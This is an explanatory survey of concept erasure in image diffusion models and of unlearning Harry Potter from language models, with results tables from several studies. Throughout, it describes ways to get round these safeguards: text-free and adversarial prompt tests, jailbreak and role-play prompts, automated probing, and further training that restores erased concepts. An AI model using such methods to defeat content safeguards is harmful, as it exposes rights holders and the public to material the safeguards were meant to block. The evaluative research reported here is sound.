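| Character | CLIP, unedited | CLIP, Snoopy erased | FID, Snoopy erased | CLIP, both erased | FID, both erased |
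|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 28.49 | 19.42 | 108.95 | 19.45 | 108.77 |
| Mickey Mouse | 26.50 | 23.92 | 4.43 | 22.55 | 83.35 |
| SpongeBob | 27.30 | 22.74 | 7.42 | 27.24 | 7.47 |
| Pikachu | 27.41 | 25.86 | 4.74 | 27.87 | 4.98 |

When CARE erased only Snoopy, his CLIP score fell by about nine points, slightly more than with AdaVD, which lowered it to 20.28. CARE also changed the other characters less than AdaVD did. AdaVD's FIDs, which are higher when pictures change more, were 5.72 for Mickey, 8.56 for SpongeBob and 5.79 for Pikachu. The FIDs for MACE, an earlier method that edits the weights, were 118.01, 111.90 and 81.99, so MACE changed pictures of Mickey and SpongeBob about as much as CARE changed pictures of Snoopy.

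The CLIP scores of the retained characters are less favourable to CARE. When it erased only Snoopy, SpongeBob's score fell by 4.56 points and Mickey's by 2.58, while AdaVD left all three retained characters' scores within 0.05 of their original values. SpongeBob's score fell to about the same level as Mickey's when CARE was erasing Mickey. This is hard to reconcile with the low FIDs, which suggest that the pictures hardly changed. SpongeBob's score also did not drop when CARE erased Snoopy and Mickey together. Upman and colleagues treat the CLIP scores as secondary and do not explain them, so the claim that CARE protects the other characters better than AdaVD depends on FID alone.

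In the joint test, CARE erased Mickey less thoroughly than AdaVD did. His score fell to 22.55 with CARE and 19.93 with AdaVD. When the researchers added SpongeBob to the characters to erase, Mickey's score with CARE barely changed, at 22.56, although SpongeBob's fell to 18.40. They see the weaker result for Mickey as a trade-off for protecting other characters. But they never erased Mickey alone, so it is unclear whether erasing him along with other characters made him harder to erase or whether CARE would erase him poorly anyway.

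The choice of retained concepts also affects how well the edit removes the character. Protecting people similar to Bruce Lee lowered his CLIP score only to 22.88, compared with 17.19 for the standard list. If a company wants to keep Luigi, protecting him may therefore also protect Mario.

CARE adds less than 1 per cent to the time it takes to make a picture, so it is practical for an online service. But anyone who downloads the model can run it without CARE, because the weights still contain everything they did before.

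### Mickey Mouse on a newer model

*Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) tested ESD and UCE on FLUX, a newer model than Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a different design. The targets were Barack Obama, Van Gogh's style and Mickey Mouse. UCE failed to erase Mickey Mouse. ESD erased the targets but also changed Donald Duck, whom the model was supposed to keep.

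A detector still found the erased concept in none of the cases with ESD but in 33 per cent with UCE, which would fit a complete failure on one of the three targets. The researchers measured the damage to other pictures with CMMD, another distance between the pictures of the edited and original models. ESD scored 1,511.69 and UCE 268.42, so ESD erased the concepts more completely but did much more damage to other pictures.

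The paper's own method edits the same kind of cross-attention matrices as UCE but limits how far the edit can go. It changes the representation of "Mickey Mouse" until its similarity to the original falls below a chosen threshold, while trying to keep at least 40 per cent of the original similarity to a more general substitute. On FLUX, the detection rate was 1 per cent and the CMMD was 239.61. Donald Duck remained recognisable in the published examples.

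This was a preliminary test with three targets. In their main experiments, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Chatthee and colleagues also erased R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, but they measured the damage from erasing characters only on everyday scenes, because they had no standard set of related characters to use. Everyday scenes are a lenient test, because a model can still draw a kitchen well after an edit that ruins its drawings of Minnie Mouse.

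### The route from words to picture

ESD and UCE both mainly change how the model responds to a particular prompt. UCE edits only the matrices through which the text enters the generator. ESD can change other weights too, but its training objective covers only the prediction for the erased prompt. A model could meet either method's objective and still be able to turn noise into Mario in some other way.

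*When Are Concepts Erased from Diffusion Models?*, a 2025 study by Kevin Lu and colleagues, examined this possibility. According to Chatthee and colleagues, it found that early methods that redirect the model's guidance hide a concept instead of destroying it. A model edited this way produces something else when prompted with "Mario" but can still draw him, whereas a model that had lost the concept could not. Both produce images without Mario for that prompt. Lu and colleagues tested erased models in other ways and found traces of the erased concept in many of them.

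Some of the clearest evidence comes from *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used seven tests to try to recover erased concepts from edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Six tests used alternative text or text embeddings, and the seventh, TINA+, used no text. One of the edited models came from STEREO, a 2025 method that repeatedly looks for text that brings the concept back and erases that too. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the concept appeared.

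| Concept and method | Ordinary prompts | Highest of six text-based tests | Text-free test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, unedited model | 76.0 | 96.0 | 76.0 |
| Van Gogh, ESD | 2.0 | 32.0 | 60.0 |
| Van Gogh, STEREO | 0.0 | 4.0 | 46.0 |
| Taylor Swift, unedited model | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Taylor Swift, ESD | 38.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| Taylor Swift, STEREO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.0 |
| Nudity, unedited model | 35.6 | 70.5 | 42.4 |
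| Nudity, UCE | 0.0 | 14.8 | 41.5 |
| Nudity, STEREO | 0.0 | 1.1 | 47.5 |

After STEREO had erased Taylor Swift, none of the ordinary prompts or text-based tests produced her, but the text-free test did in 94 per cent of cases. UCE stopped ordinary prompts from producing nudity but made almost no difference to the text-free result. These models no longer connected the words to the picture, but they could still mostly make the picture.

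The text-free test's results must depend at least partly on what remains in the model, because the test never recovered Van Gogh from a model that Xiang and colleagues had edited with their own method. This matters because a test could be misleading if it supplied the concept itself, much as a detailed description might help a model draw a character it had never seen.

### Training on pictures without the character

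Xiang and colleagues developed VisualErase, a method that gives the model an explicit example of what to draw instead. For each picture that contains the concept, they made a second version without it and kept the rest as similar as possible. In a picture of Taylor Swift, for example, they changed the face but kept the pose, clothes and background. A company could do something similar for Mario by replacing him with another man in the same scene.

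The program adds noise to the original picture and calculates the prediction that would lead to the edited one:

target = (noisy picture − a × edited picture) / s

Here a and s are the proportions of picture and noise at that step. The model trains on this target both with the prompt and without text. Another term keeps its predictions for the edited pictures close to those of the original model.

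The researchers left out one part of the training at a time to find what caused the improvement. When they trained the model only with prompts, the text-free test still recovered Van Gogh in 66 per cent of cases. The rate was 2 per cent when they trained it only without text, and zero when they did both. The pictures and the target were the same each time, so the difference came from whether the training covered generation without text.

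The result also depended on which weights the method changed. When the full training could change only the cross-attention matrices that UCE edits, the text-free test recovered Van Gogh in 46 per cent of cases. This fell to zero when the training could change all the attention layers.

VisualErase has the best results of the robust methods compared here. The next table gives the highest recovery rate in any test, and the FID for everyday scenes before and after the edit. This FID compares the model's pictures with real photographs, so even the unedited model does not score 0.

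| Method and concept | Highest recovery rate | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualErase, Van Gogh | 0% | 14.0 | 14.7 |
| VisualErase, Taylor Swift | 8% | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| VisualErase, nudity | 0.1% | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| AEGIS, nudity | 12.06% | 16.7 | 17.43 |

The 8 per cent figure for Taylor Swift may be too high. Xiang and colleagues published all eight pictures that the detector counted as her in the text-based tests, and they argue that none looks like her. The text-free test counted her in a further 6 per cent of cases.

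In AEGIS, Li and colleagues explain that erasing a single word fails because that word may be far from the centre of the concept. Their training program therefore keeps searching for a text embedding nearer the centre and uses it to calculate the target. Three text-based tests recovered nudity in 12.06, 8.45 and 3.52 per cent of cases with AEGIS, compared with 87.94, 73.24 and 69.72 per cent with ESD. AEGIS was not given the text-free test, so its results don't show whether the model lost the concept or whether the concept only became harder to reach through text.

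Robust erasure can severely damage the concepts a model is meant to keep. In Chatthee and colleagues' experiments, STEREO's model had a CMMD of 139.47, compared with 1.43 for their own, gentler method (lower is better). One test recovered nudity from STEREO's model in 4 per cent of cases and from theirs in 20 per cent. In another test, the rates were 8 per cent for STEREO and 83 per cent for their method.

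VisualErase and AEGIS seem to avoid most of this damage, judging by their FIDs, but these scores again come from everyday scenes. Xiang and colleagues do not report whether erasing Van Gogh changed how the model imitates other painters, or whether erasing Taylor Swift changed how it draws other singers. Neither team tested a fictional character. The results also depend on the tests available at the time. STEREO looked almost perfect until Xiang and colleagues tried the text-free test, which some of them had developed, and a future test may find the erased concepts in VisualErase's models.

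After VisualErase erased nudity from an image model, the model sometimes drew a blur over part of the body instead of clothes. The model generated the blur itself and put it in the right place, so it probably still has some information about where the nudity would have been.

### When someone trains the model again

People who download an image model often train it further to add a subject or style of their own. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an erasure survives this training. They erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then trained the edited model on four photographs of a dog. For the training they used three common techniques: DreamBooth, which teaches a model a particular subject; LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights; and Custom Diffusion, which changes selected parts of the model.

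The table shows how often, as a percentage, ordinary prompts for the erased concept produced it before and after the training on dogs. SHACE is the researchers' own method.

| Concept and method | Before | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun, ESD | 2 | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| Gun, UCE | 8 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Gun, SHACE | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Nudity, ESD | 44 | 50 | 57 | 34 |
| Nudity, UCE | 28 | 54 | 53 | 58 |
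| Nudity, SHACE | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Van Gogh, ESD | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Van Gogh, UCE | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Van Gogh, SHACE | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

ESD's model produced guns for 2 per cent of the prompts at first and 24 per cent after DreamBooth fine-tuning on photographs of a dog. Those photographs cannot teach a model to draw guns, so the model must have kept much of that ability after the edit. The rate at which UCE's model produced nudity roughly doubled with all three techniques.

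Most of the changes for Van Gogh were small, however, and ESD's rate for nudity fell after Custom Diffusion. Many of the rates are multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests that each test used about 50 prompts. If so, a rise from 2 to 6 per cent would be only two more pictures.

Prompts designed to get round the erasure worked more often. In one such test, ESD's model drew guns in 20 per cent of cases before the training on dogs and in 46 to 60 per cent afterwards. For SHACE, the rate rose from 10 per cent to between 16 and 22 per cent.

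SHACE is designed to make the erasure in parts of an image model where later training is less likely to undo it. The model's attention layers contain many parallel units called heads. Li and colleagues found that some heads change little when people train the original model on new subjects. If an erasure had altered these stable heads, later training tended to move them back towards their original behaviour. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged and edits the model elsewhere.

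The evidence for this explanation is mixed. After DreamBooth, the rate for guns rose from 0 to 34 per cent with no heads frozen, but only to 6 per cent with the 30 most stable heads frozen. Freezing 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones kept it to 4 per cent. For ordinary prompts, freezing some heads seems to matter more than choosing the right ones. Choosing the most stable heads did help against prompts designed to get round the erasure, which succeeded in 16 per cent of cases with those heads frozen, 42 per cent with random ones and 38 per cent with the least stable.

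None of these experiments included a character, but they matter for a company that publishes a model edited to no longer draw Mario. A user who trains the model on pictures of a dog could unintentionally restore its ability to draw him, and the company would have no way of knowing.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee if someone deliberately trains the model on the erased concept. Recovering Mario this way would be weaker evidence that the original edit failed, because a model that was never trained on him can also learn to draw him from pictures. For the same reason, even a perfect erasure would not permanently stop an open model from drawing him.

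### Identifying what a company has erased

A company may not want to reveal which characters it has erased, since the list could point to complaints or private agreements. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models' edited weights with the public originals and identified the exact set of erased concepts in nearly all their tests. Most of the tests involved ordinary objects. A company that publishes only the edited version prevents this particular comparison.

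A rights holder could use the same kind of comparison to check a company's claim that it had erased Mario from an open model. The weights might confirm that someone had made an edit aimed at him, but they would not show that the edit had worked, because a model with redirected guidance also has edited weights.

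## Training a language model to forget Harry Potter

A filter for copied text still lets a language model write new *Harry Potter* stories. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) of Microsoft tried to make an already trained model forget the series altogether. They used Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Their method took about one hour of computing on graphics processors, compared with more than 184,000 hours to train the model.

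The model is now outdated and there are several newer alternatives to this method, but Harry Potter is still a standard test case for unlearning in text.

### Finding another word for "Ron"

Eldan and Russinovich give two reasons why gradient ascent, the obvious approach of training in reverse on the books, works badly. First, most words in a novel have little to do with its story. Second, if a character says "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", penalising that word mainly damages the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves.

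The other problem appears with the prompt "Harry Potter's two best friends are". The original model gives almost all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". Reverse training needs many steps to lower the probability of "Ron", and then "Hermione" becomes the most likely next word.

The model therefore needs a replacement to learn, ideally the word that a model never trained on the books would predict. Eldan and Russinovich call this the generic prediction. They had no such model but could easily make the opposite, so they trained a copy of Llama further on the books and on AI-written discussions of them, about 3.1 million tokens in all. This "reinforced" model readily brings up the series even when nothing in the prompt refers to it. For example, it continues "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione.

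If a word's score rises in the reinforced model, the word is probably specific to the books. The method lowers such scores:

generic = baseline − a × max(0, reinforced − baseline)

The baseline is the score that the original model gives a token before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. Eldan and Russinovich set *a* to 5. The following table applies the formula to the words after "Harry's two best friends are", with invented scores and only four candidates.

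| Next token | Baseline | Reinforced | Rise | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 12.0 | 13.2 | 1.2 | 12.0 − 5 × 1.2 = 6.0 |
| Hermione | 11.5 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 11.5 − 5 × 1.0 = 6.5 |
| a | 8.0 | 7.5 | none | 8.0 |
| Sarah | 7.4 | 7.0 | none | 7.4 |

With the baseline scores, the softmax gives "Ron" and "Hermione" a combined probability of 98 per cent. With the generic scores, their combined probability is 19 per cent and "a" becomes the most probable token, so the program uses "a" as the new training target. After the real training, Llama's answer was "a talking cat and a dragon".

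The max(0, …) in the formula leaves a token's score unchanged if reinforcement lowered it. Without the max, the formula would have raised the score of "a" to 10.5 just because the reinforced model gave it a lower score.

The formula fails if the reinforced model predicts the plot too accurately. Suppose it predicts Hermione in one scene, and so lowers Ron's score from 12.0 to 11.8. The formula then leaves Ron's score at 12.0, and he remains the target. The formula also does little when the original model already assigns a name a probability of almost 1, because more training on the books can hardly raise the score. Used alone, this part of the method failed even on simple prompts about Harry's best friends.

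### Renaming everyone at Hogwarts

Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the books and suggest an ordinary substitute for each. Harry becomes Jon, Ron becomes Tom, Hogwarts becomes Mystic Academy and Quidditch becomes Skyball. A program makes these substitutions throughout the text, and the original model then predicts each next word of the renamed version.

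These predictions replace the baseline in the formula. Ron is an unlikely continuation of "Jon's two best friends are", so his score from the original model might be only 4.0. The reinforced model is still given the real sentence, and its score for him is 13.2. His generic score is then 4.0 − 5 × 9.2 = −42. Even in the scene where his reinforced score was 11.8, the result is −35, so he can no longer become the target.

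In the last step, the original model trains on the real text of the books, with the generic words as targets. About 150 training steps are enough for it to learn to continue passages about Harry, Ron and Hermione as if they were generic characters.

Eldan and Russinovich describe the aim as breaking the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic", rather than deleting the name. Giving "Harry" the same embedding as "Jon" would not achieve this, because a user could write the prompt with the substitute names and translate the answer back.

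Renaming can teach the model to contradict itself. In the text "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the target for the last word would be "Jon". The program therefore trains on each name only at its first appearance in a passage, and lowers the scores of substitutes for names that have already appeared.

### What the first tests found

To measure the result, Eldan and Russinovich wrote 300 prompts with GPT-4's help and scored the model's continuations for "familiarity" with the series. Details unique to the books counted five times as much as general wizardry that the prompt had not suggested. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, mostly in the first 20 training steps. In a separate check, the probability that the model would follow "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" fell from 22 per cent to zero.

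The model lost little general ability. Its scores on seven standard tests of reasoning and knowledge fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. Renaming without the reinforced model could reach the same familiarity score, but it lowered the scores on those tests more.

Some knowledge of Harry Potter still leaked into the model's answers. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model named Hogwarts but attributed it to a different series. It also correctly supplied "Mudblood", the books' insult for wizards with non-magical parents. Eldan and Russinovich argue that all the leaks they found were things a Wikipedia article might cover and did not require reading the books.

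"Who's Harry Potter?" acknowledges that its tests might miss what a determined user could extract, and the researchers published the model so that others could try. The paper also warns that Harry Potter may be an unusually easy target, because the books are full of invented names that a program can find and replace, while a textbook consists largely of ideas in ordinary words. GPT-4's knowledge of the series may also have helped with the renaming.

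### Eight harder tests

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the published model more rigorously in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They confirmed that, on plain prompts, its familiarity with Harry Potter was 77 per cent below the original model's. They then looked for ways to recover the lost knowledge and checked whether the model's knowledge of other subjects had been damaged.

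| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages | Does the forgetting hold in Spanish and Russian? | Apparently, but the original model also scored much lower |
| Jailbreaks | Can prompts designed to defeat restrictions recover knowledge? | Modest increase in familiarity |
| Context | Does a summary, or the opening of the first book, revive other details? | Familiarity rose |
| Further training | Do 800 or 8,000 sentences from the books restore it? | 8,000 sentences brought it close to the original model's usual score |
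| Trivia | Can the model answer questions about the series? | Nearly as well as the original, and better on short answers |
| Hidden states | Can a probe find the right answer inside the model? | On easy questions, as well as in the original |
| Simple instruction | Would telling the original model to act ignorant work as well? | No, its familiarity stayed higher |
| Side effects | Does the model know less about related subjects? | Yes, in four of five |

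The trivia results are the strongest evidence against the claim that the model forgot Harry Potter. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 1,239 questions, then asked each one in two forms. One form required a short written answer, and the other offered two choices, so the model only had to reply "A" or "B". The unlearned model did nearly as well as the original on the two-choice questions and slightly better on the short answers.

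Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity score overstates how well the 2023 method works. To score highly, a model has to continue a story with words from the series, which is what the training discouraged. A model can answer a quiz question by choosing "A", without using any of those words.

The original tests, which covered general knowledge and common sense, also failed to detect the side effects. Lynch and colleagues wrote about 50 prompts on each of five neighbouring subjects: English mythology, the making of the Harry Potter films, *Dungeons & Dragons*, *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Wizard of Oz*. The model became less familiar with four of the five, and the drop was clear for mythology and the films. A company that trained its model to forget Harry Potter this way might therefore also make it less familiar with Merlin, a character in the public domain.

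Several of the tests produced familiarity scores above 0.09, which Lynch and colleagues call the baseline. That baseline is the unlearned model's own score on plain prompts, so the higher scores show that plain prompts miss some of what the model can produce. They don't show how much of the answer came from the model's memory of the books, because a plot summary or 8,000 sentences of the text would help any model.

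### What a model can guess

Suppose a user asks a language model what a boy is if he has a wand and has just received a letter from a school of magic. Any competent model will answer "wizard", whether or not it was trained on *Harry Potter*. An answer therefore counts as a leak only if it is better than the answer of a comparable model that was never trained on the books.

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built such a comparison. They began with ICLM-7B, a language model whose training data did not include the books. They trained one copy on the seven novels and a fan-written wiki about them, and another on the wiki alone. The second copy shows how well a model should do if it has perfectly forgotten the novels.

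They then tried gradient ascent on the first copy, along with the 2023 method and two others:

- Negative preference optimization, or NPO, also pushes the books' probability down, but the push weakens as the text becomes less likely than it was in the original model. This is meant to prevent the collapse that gradient ascent often causes.
- A task vector records how each weight changes when the model trains further on the books. Unlearning subtracts those changes from the original weights.

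This study uses a version of the 2023 method that combines the probabilities of the original and reinforced models while they answer. That version leaves out the renaming and the final training, so the study's results do not apply to the model that Eldan and Russinovich published.

The table shows how closely each model's answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. For recitation, the model had to continue passages from the novels. Two of the methods also appear in a version with an extra term that keeps the model's predictions on the wiki close to their original values.

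| Model | Recitation | Questions on the novels | Questions on the wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on novels and wiki | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Trained on wiki only | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, extra term | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO, extra term | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Task vector | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| 2023 method, at run time | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

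The model that was not trained on the novels scored 28.9 on questions about them. A score of 25 after unlearning is therefore slightly below what perfect forgetting would produce, though without this baseline it would look like a serious leak. Training on the novels added 30.5 points to the baseline, and the 2023 method left 26.8 of them (88 per cent) in place, although it prevented nearly all the recitation.

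A score of zero on the novels doesn't show success either. Gradient ascent and plain NPO scored zero because they ruined the model, which could no longer answer questions about the wiki. With the extra term, NPO came close to the right score on the novels, but the model lost about a third of its original score on the wiki, even though it was supposed to retain that knowledge.

The baseline in this experiment reflects more than guesswork because the wiki contains many facts about the series. It measures what a model should know after forgetting the novels but not everything written about them. A rights holder who wanted the character gone would need a stricter comparison. Ren and colleagues add that knowledge from brief, recent training, like the novels here, is easier to isolate than knowledge acquired throughout a model's original training. Results on a commercial model could therefore be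 worse.

A baseline is even more important with stronger tests. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that some of the most powerful probes work about as well on models that never trained on the text.

### Searching for leaks automatically

Tran To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, automated the search for remaining knowledge. Their program adds text to a prompt and adjusts that text until the answer contains a reference to the series that was not in the prompt. They tested four open models, with 2.7 to 13 billion weights, on 250 of the prompts from 2023 and the question "Who is Harry Potter?" Two OpenAI models checked the answers for genuine names and terms from the books, and made no mistakes in a trial on 50 questions.

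Tran To and Le compared the same four methods: gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and the 2023 method. They give no leakage rates for gradient ascent and NPO because those methods left the models unable to predict ordinary English. For the other two, the table shows the percentage of prompts that produced a reference to the series.

| Model | Original, plain prompts | 2023 method, plain | 2023 method, probed | Task vector, plain | Task vector, probed |
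|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.7 | 0 | 8.4 | under 1 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.7 | 15.5 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 45.8 | 84.9 |

Eldan and Russinovich's method held up fairly well on Llama 2 7B, the model they had used. On the two stronger models, it failed for more than half of the prompts after the search adjusted them, and task vectors did worse.

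Tran To and Le suggest that larger models have more capacity to conceal what they were supposed to forget. A simpler explanation is that these models knew more about Harry Potter before unlearning, so the same amount of unlearning removed a smaller part of it. Both larger models already leaked on plain prompts. The low rates for task vectors on the two weaker models don't show success either, because both models had become more than a hundred times worse at predicting ordinary text, by the standard measure, and could hardly have given a sensible answer about anything.

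Some of the rates after probing are higher than the original model's rate on plain prompts. Task vectors cannot have added any knowledge of Harry Potter to Llama 3.1, so the adjusted prompts must be better at bringing out references than plain ones. Tran To and Le did not probe the original models, so it is unclear how much better. The search also steers the answer towards an opening on a magical theme, and the example of such an opening in their paper contains Harry Potter's name, so some of the references may come from the search itself.

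The study did include a model trained without the books, ICLM-7B again, but not in the leakage test. Tran To and Le used it to measure a "forget quality gap", which is meant to show how far each unlearned model is from one without the books. Llama 3.1 with a task vector had an almost perfect gap of 0.006, yet it also had the highest leakage rate of all. ICLM differs from Llama 3.1 in its training data and many other ways, so a small gap between them is weak evidence that Llama has forgotten Harry Potter. A fair baseline has to be the same kind of model, trained the same way but without the books, as in the experiment by Lee and colleagues.

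Invented words are better evidence of remaining knowledge than "wizard", since nobody could guess them from the question. When probed, Llama 2 7B trained with the 2023 method produced "Quaffle", the name of a ball in Quidditch, but called all four balls Quaffles. Alkhatib and colleagues got similar answers from the model that Eldan and Russinovich published, using prompts that didn't name Harry or the series. It described Quaffle as a sport in Terry Pratchett's *Discworld* novels. Asked who made a magical map, it wrongly mentioned Beauxbatons, a French school from the Harry Potter books.

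Both answers contain words from the series and get the facts wrong. This is roughly what one would expect from a method meant to break the links between names rather than delete the names. The result may be good enough for a company that wants to avoid new Harry Potter stories. It is poor evidence that the books are gone from the model, although the words could also have come from websites about the series.

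### Forgetting the facts around a fact

Work from 2026 has addressed some of these weaknesses. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that a model can infer a forgotten fact from others it retains. For example, a model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it retains the fact that Arthur is their father or that Molly is their mother.

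Deleting every supporting fact would remove too much, so the method selects the facts that break every chain with the lowest total confidence, as measured by the model's confidence in each fact. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.6 that he is Ginny's, and 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.7 that she is Ginny's. Deleting either fact in a chain breaks it. The method would therefore delete the two facts about Ginny, with a total confidence of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, and keep the two about Ron.

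They tested this on 100 facts about the series in two current open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. The table shows the results with gradient ascent as the unlearning method. The forgetting score, from 0 to 1, measures how thoroughly the known chains are broken. The next column gives the share of neighbouring facts for which the model's answer stayed the same, and the last gives the model's accuracy on a general reasoning test.

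| Model | What the training targeted | Forgetting | Neighbouring facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Nothing (original model) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Qwen | The 100 facts | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen | All supporting facts too | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Qwen | Cheapest set | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Gemma | Nothing (original model) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Gemma | The 100 facts | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
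| Gemma | All supporting facts too | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma | Cheapest set | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Deleting all the supporting facts broke Gemma, while deleting only a minimal set improved the forgetting without that damage. On Qwen, the forgetting also improved, but the model lost neighbouring facts. The forgetting score measures whether the model still has the facts needed for an inference, not whether it makes the inference, and the evaluation doesn't include a comparison with a model that was never trained on the books.

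The method also becomes less effective as the list of facts to forget grows. Averaged over five unlearning techniques on Qwen, the forgetting score was 0.99 for 50 facts, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The seven novels contain thousands of facts, so this approach is still far from removing the whole series.

Papers on other new methods report much cleaner results on Harry Potter as a whole. *CALIBURN* (2026) reduced a model's score on questions about the series from 39.99 to 0.74, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 60.45 to 59.10. The forgetting also held when prompts used role-play to discourage the model from refusing or evading.

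This is a far better trade-off than most earlier methods offered. But a model that was never trained on the books should still get some answers right by chance or from the wording of the questions, as the one in *MUSE* did. The two sets of questions are different, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, a score as close to zero as 0.74 may mean that the model has learned to avoid the subject.

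A company may not need the novels themselves to make a model forget Harry Potter. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) found that AI-written textbook chapters about the books removed knowledge of the series more effectively than excerpts from the novels did. One plausible reason is that a textbook states facts directly, while a page of dialogue may contain hardly any.

### When the model trains again

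Further training can undo unlearning in language models too. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that an earlier evaluation recovered more than 88 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge this way. The paper's explanation is that existing methods mostly change the dominant patterns in a model's hidden states, and further training easily reverses those changes. A new method that also alters weaker patterns kept most of its changes.

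The most convincing result so far comes from a model designed from the start to make forgetting possible. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a network in which some of the units are divided into two groups. The first group is active for every text. Each source of training text has its own small selection of units from the second group, and that selection is active only when the model trains on that source. To make the model forget a source, the operator stops using its selection.

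Training needs no labels showing which facts belong to which source. Both the selected units and the shared units start to learn a fact that appears only in *Harry Potter*, but the selected units learn it sooner because changes from every other text interfere with it in the shared units. Once the selected units predict the fact well, training does little more to strengthen it in the shared units, and what they had learned of it fades. Facts that many sources repeat end up in the shared units, so they remain when the selected units are removed.

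Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights on the seven Harry Potter books and a large collection of web pages, which they divided into 5,000 groups by topic. They trained a second model of the same size on the web pages alone. The second model gave them a kind of baseline that most earlier work lacked.

With the Harry Potter selection switched off, the model matched the one that had never read the books in four tests:

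- how well it predicted the text of the novels
- how it did on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions
- how hard an automated search had to work to make it reproduce passages
- how quickly it learned the books when it trained on part of them again

The last comparison includes a model that learns the books from scratch, which the retraining test by Lynch and colleagues lacked. The model with its selection switched off learned the books no faster than this one did. But fewer than ten training steps undid the forgetting in an ordinary model that had unlearned the books with NPO.

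The model with this design matched a standard model on four general tests, within the margin of error. A larger trial used Wikipedia, treating each of about 6 million articles as a separate source. Switching off one article removed the facts found only in that article and kept those that also appeared in other articles. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

This evidence is strong, but it comes from a small model. With the selection switched on, the model continued the first sentence of the series with names such as Hogwarts and Madame Maxime, in sentences that barely made sense. Nobody has yet shown that the method works at the size of a commercial model, which may learn the same story from many sources. A company also has to define the sources before training, so it cannot apply the method to a model it already has, and a later complaint may not match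 the sources it defined.

Switching off a selection leaves its weights in place, so a company that publishes the model would have to set those weights to zero. Ghosal and colleagues say this is possible, but their main tests switched selections off instead. Since the selections overlap, zeroing one would slightly affect others. In the Wikipedia model, each article used 100 of the 8,000 units in the pool, so zeroing one article's selection would remove one or two units from the average selection for another article.

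The comparison model had never trained on the novels, but it had trained on billions of words from the web, where people often discuss Harry Potter. Matching it therefore shows that the model trained to forget has lost what it learned from the books, but that model may still retain information about the character from other text.

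## How a model can fall silent about something it still represents

Researchers have recovered Harry Potter and Taylor Swift from models that had stopped producing them, but those models are too large for anyone to trace exactly how the information survived. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied the problem in a network with only 144 adjustable numbers, where they could follow one feature from input to output.

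### Sixteen features in four dimensions

The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The input x is a list of sixteen numbers, one for each feature. A feature is present in about a tenth of the inputs, with a strength between 0.2 and 1, and is zero in the rest. The network works in two steps:

h = Ex

output = ReLU(Uh + b)

The encoder E compresses the sixteen numbers into a hidden state h of four numbers. The decoder U turns h back into sixteen scores, and the bias b adds a fixed amount to each one. ReLU then replaces every negative score with zero.

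Each of the sixteen features has its own direction in the four-dimensional hidden state. At most four directions can be at right angles to one another there, so the features have to overlap. The network still works fairly well because few features are present at once and ReLU cuts off much of the weak interference between them.

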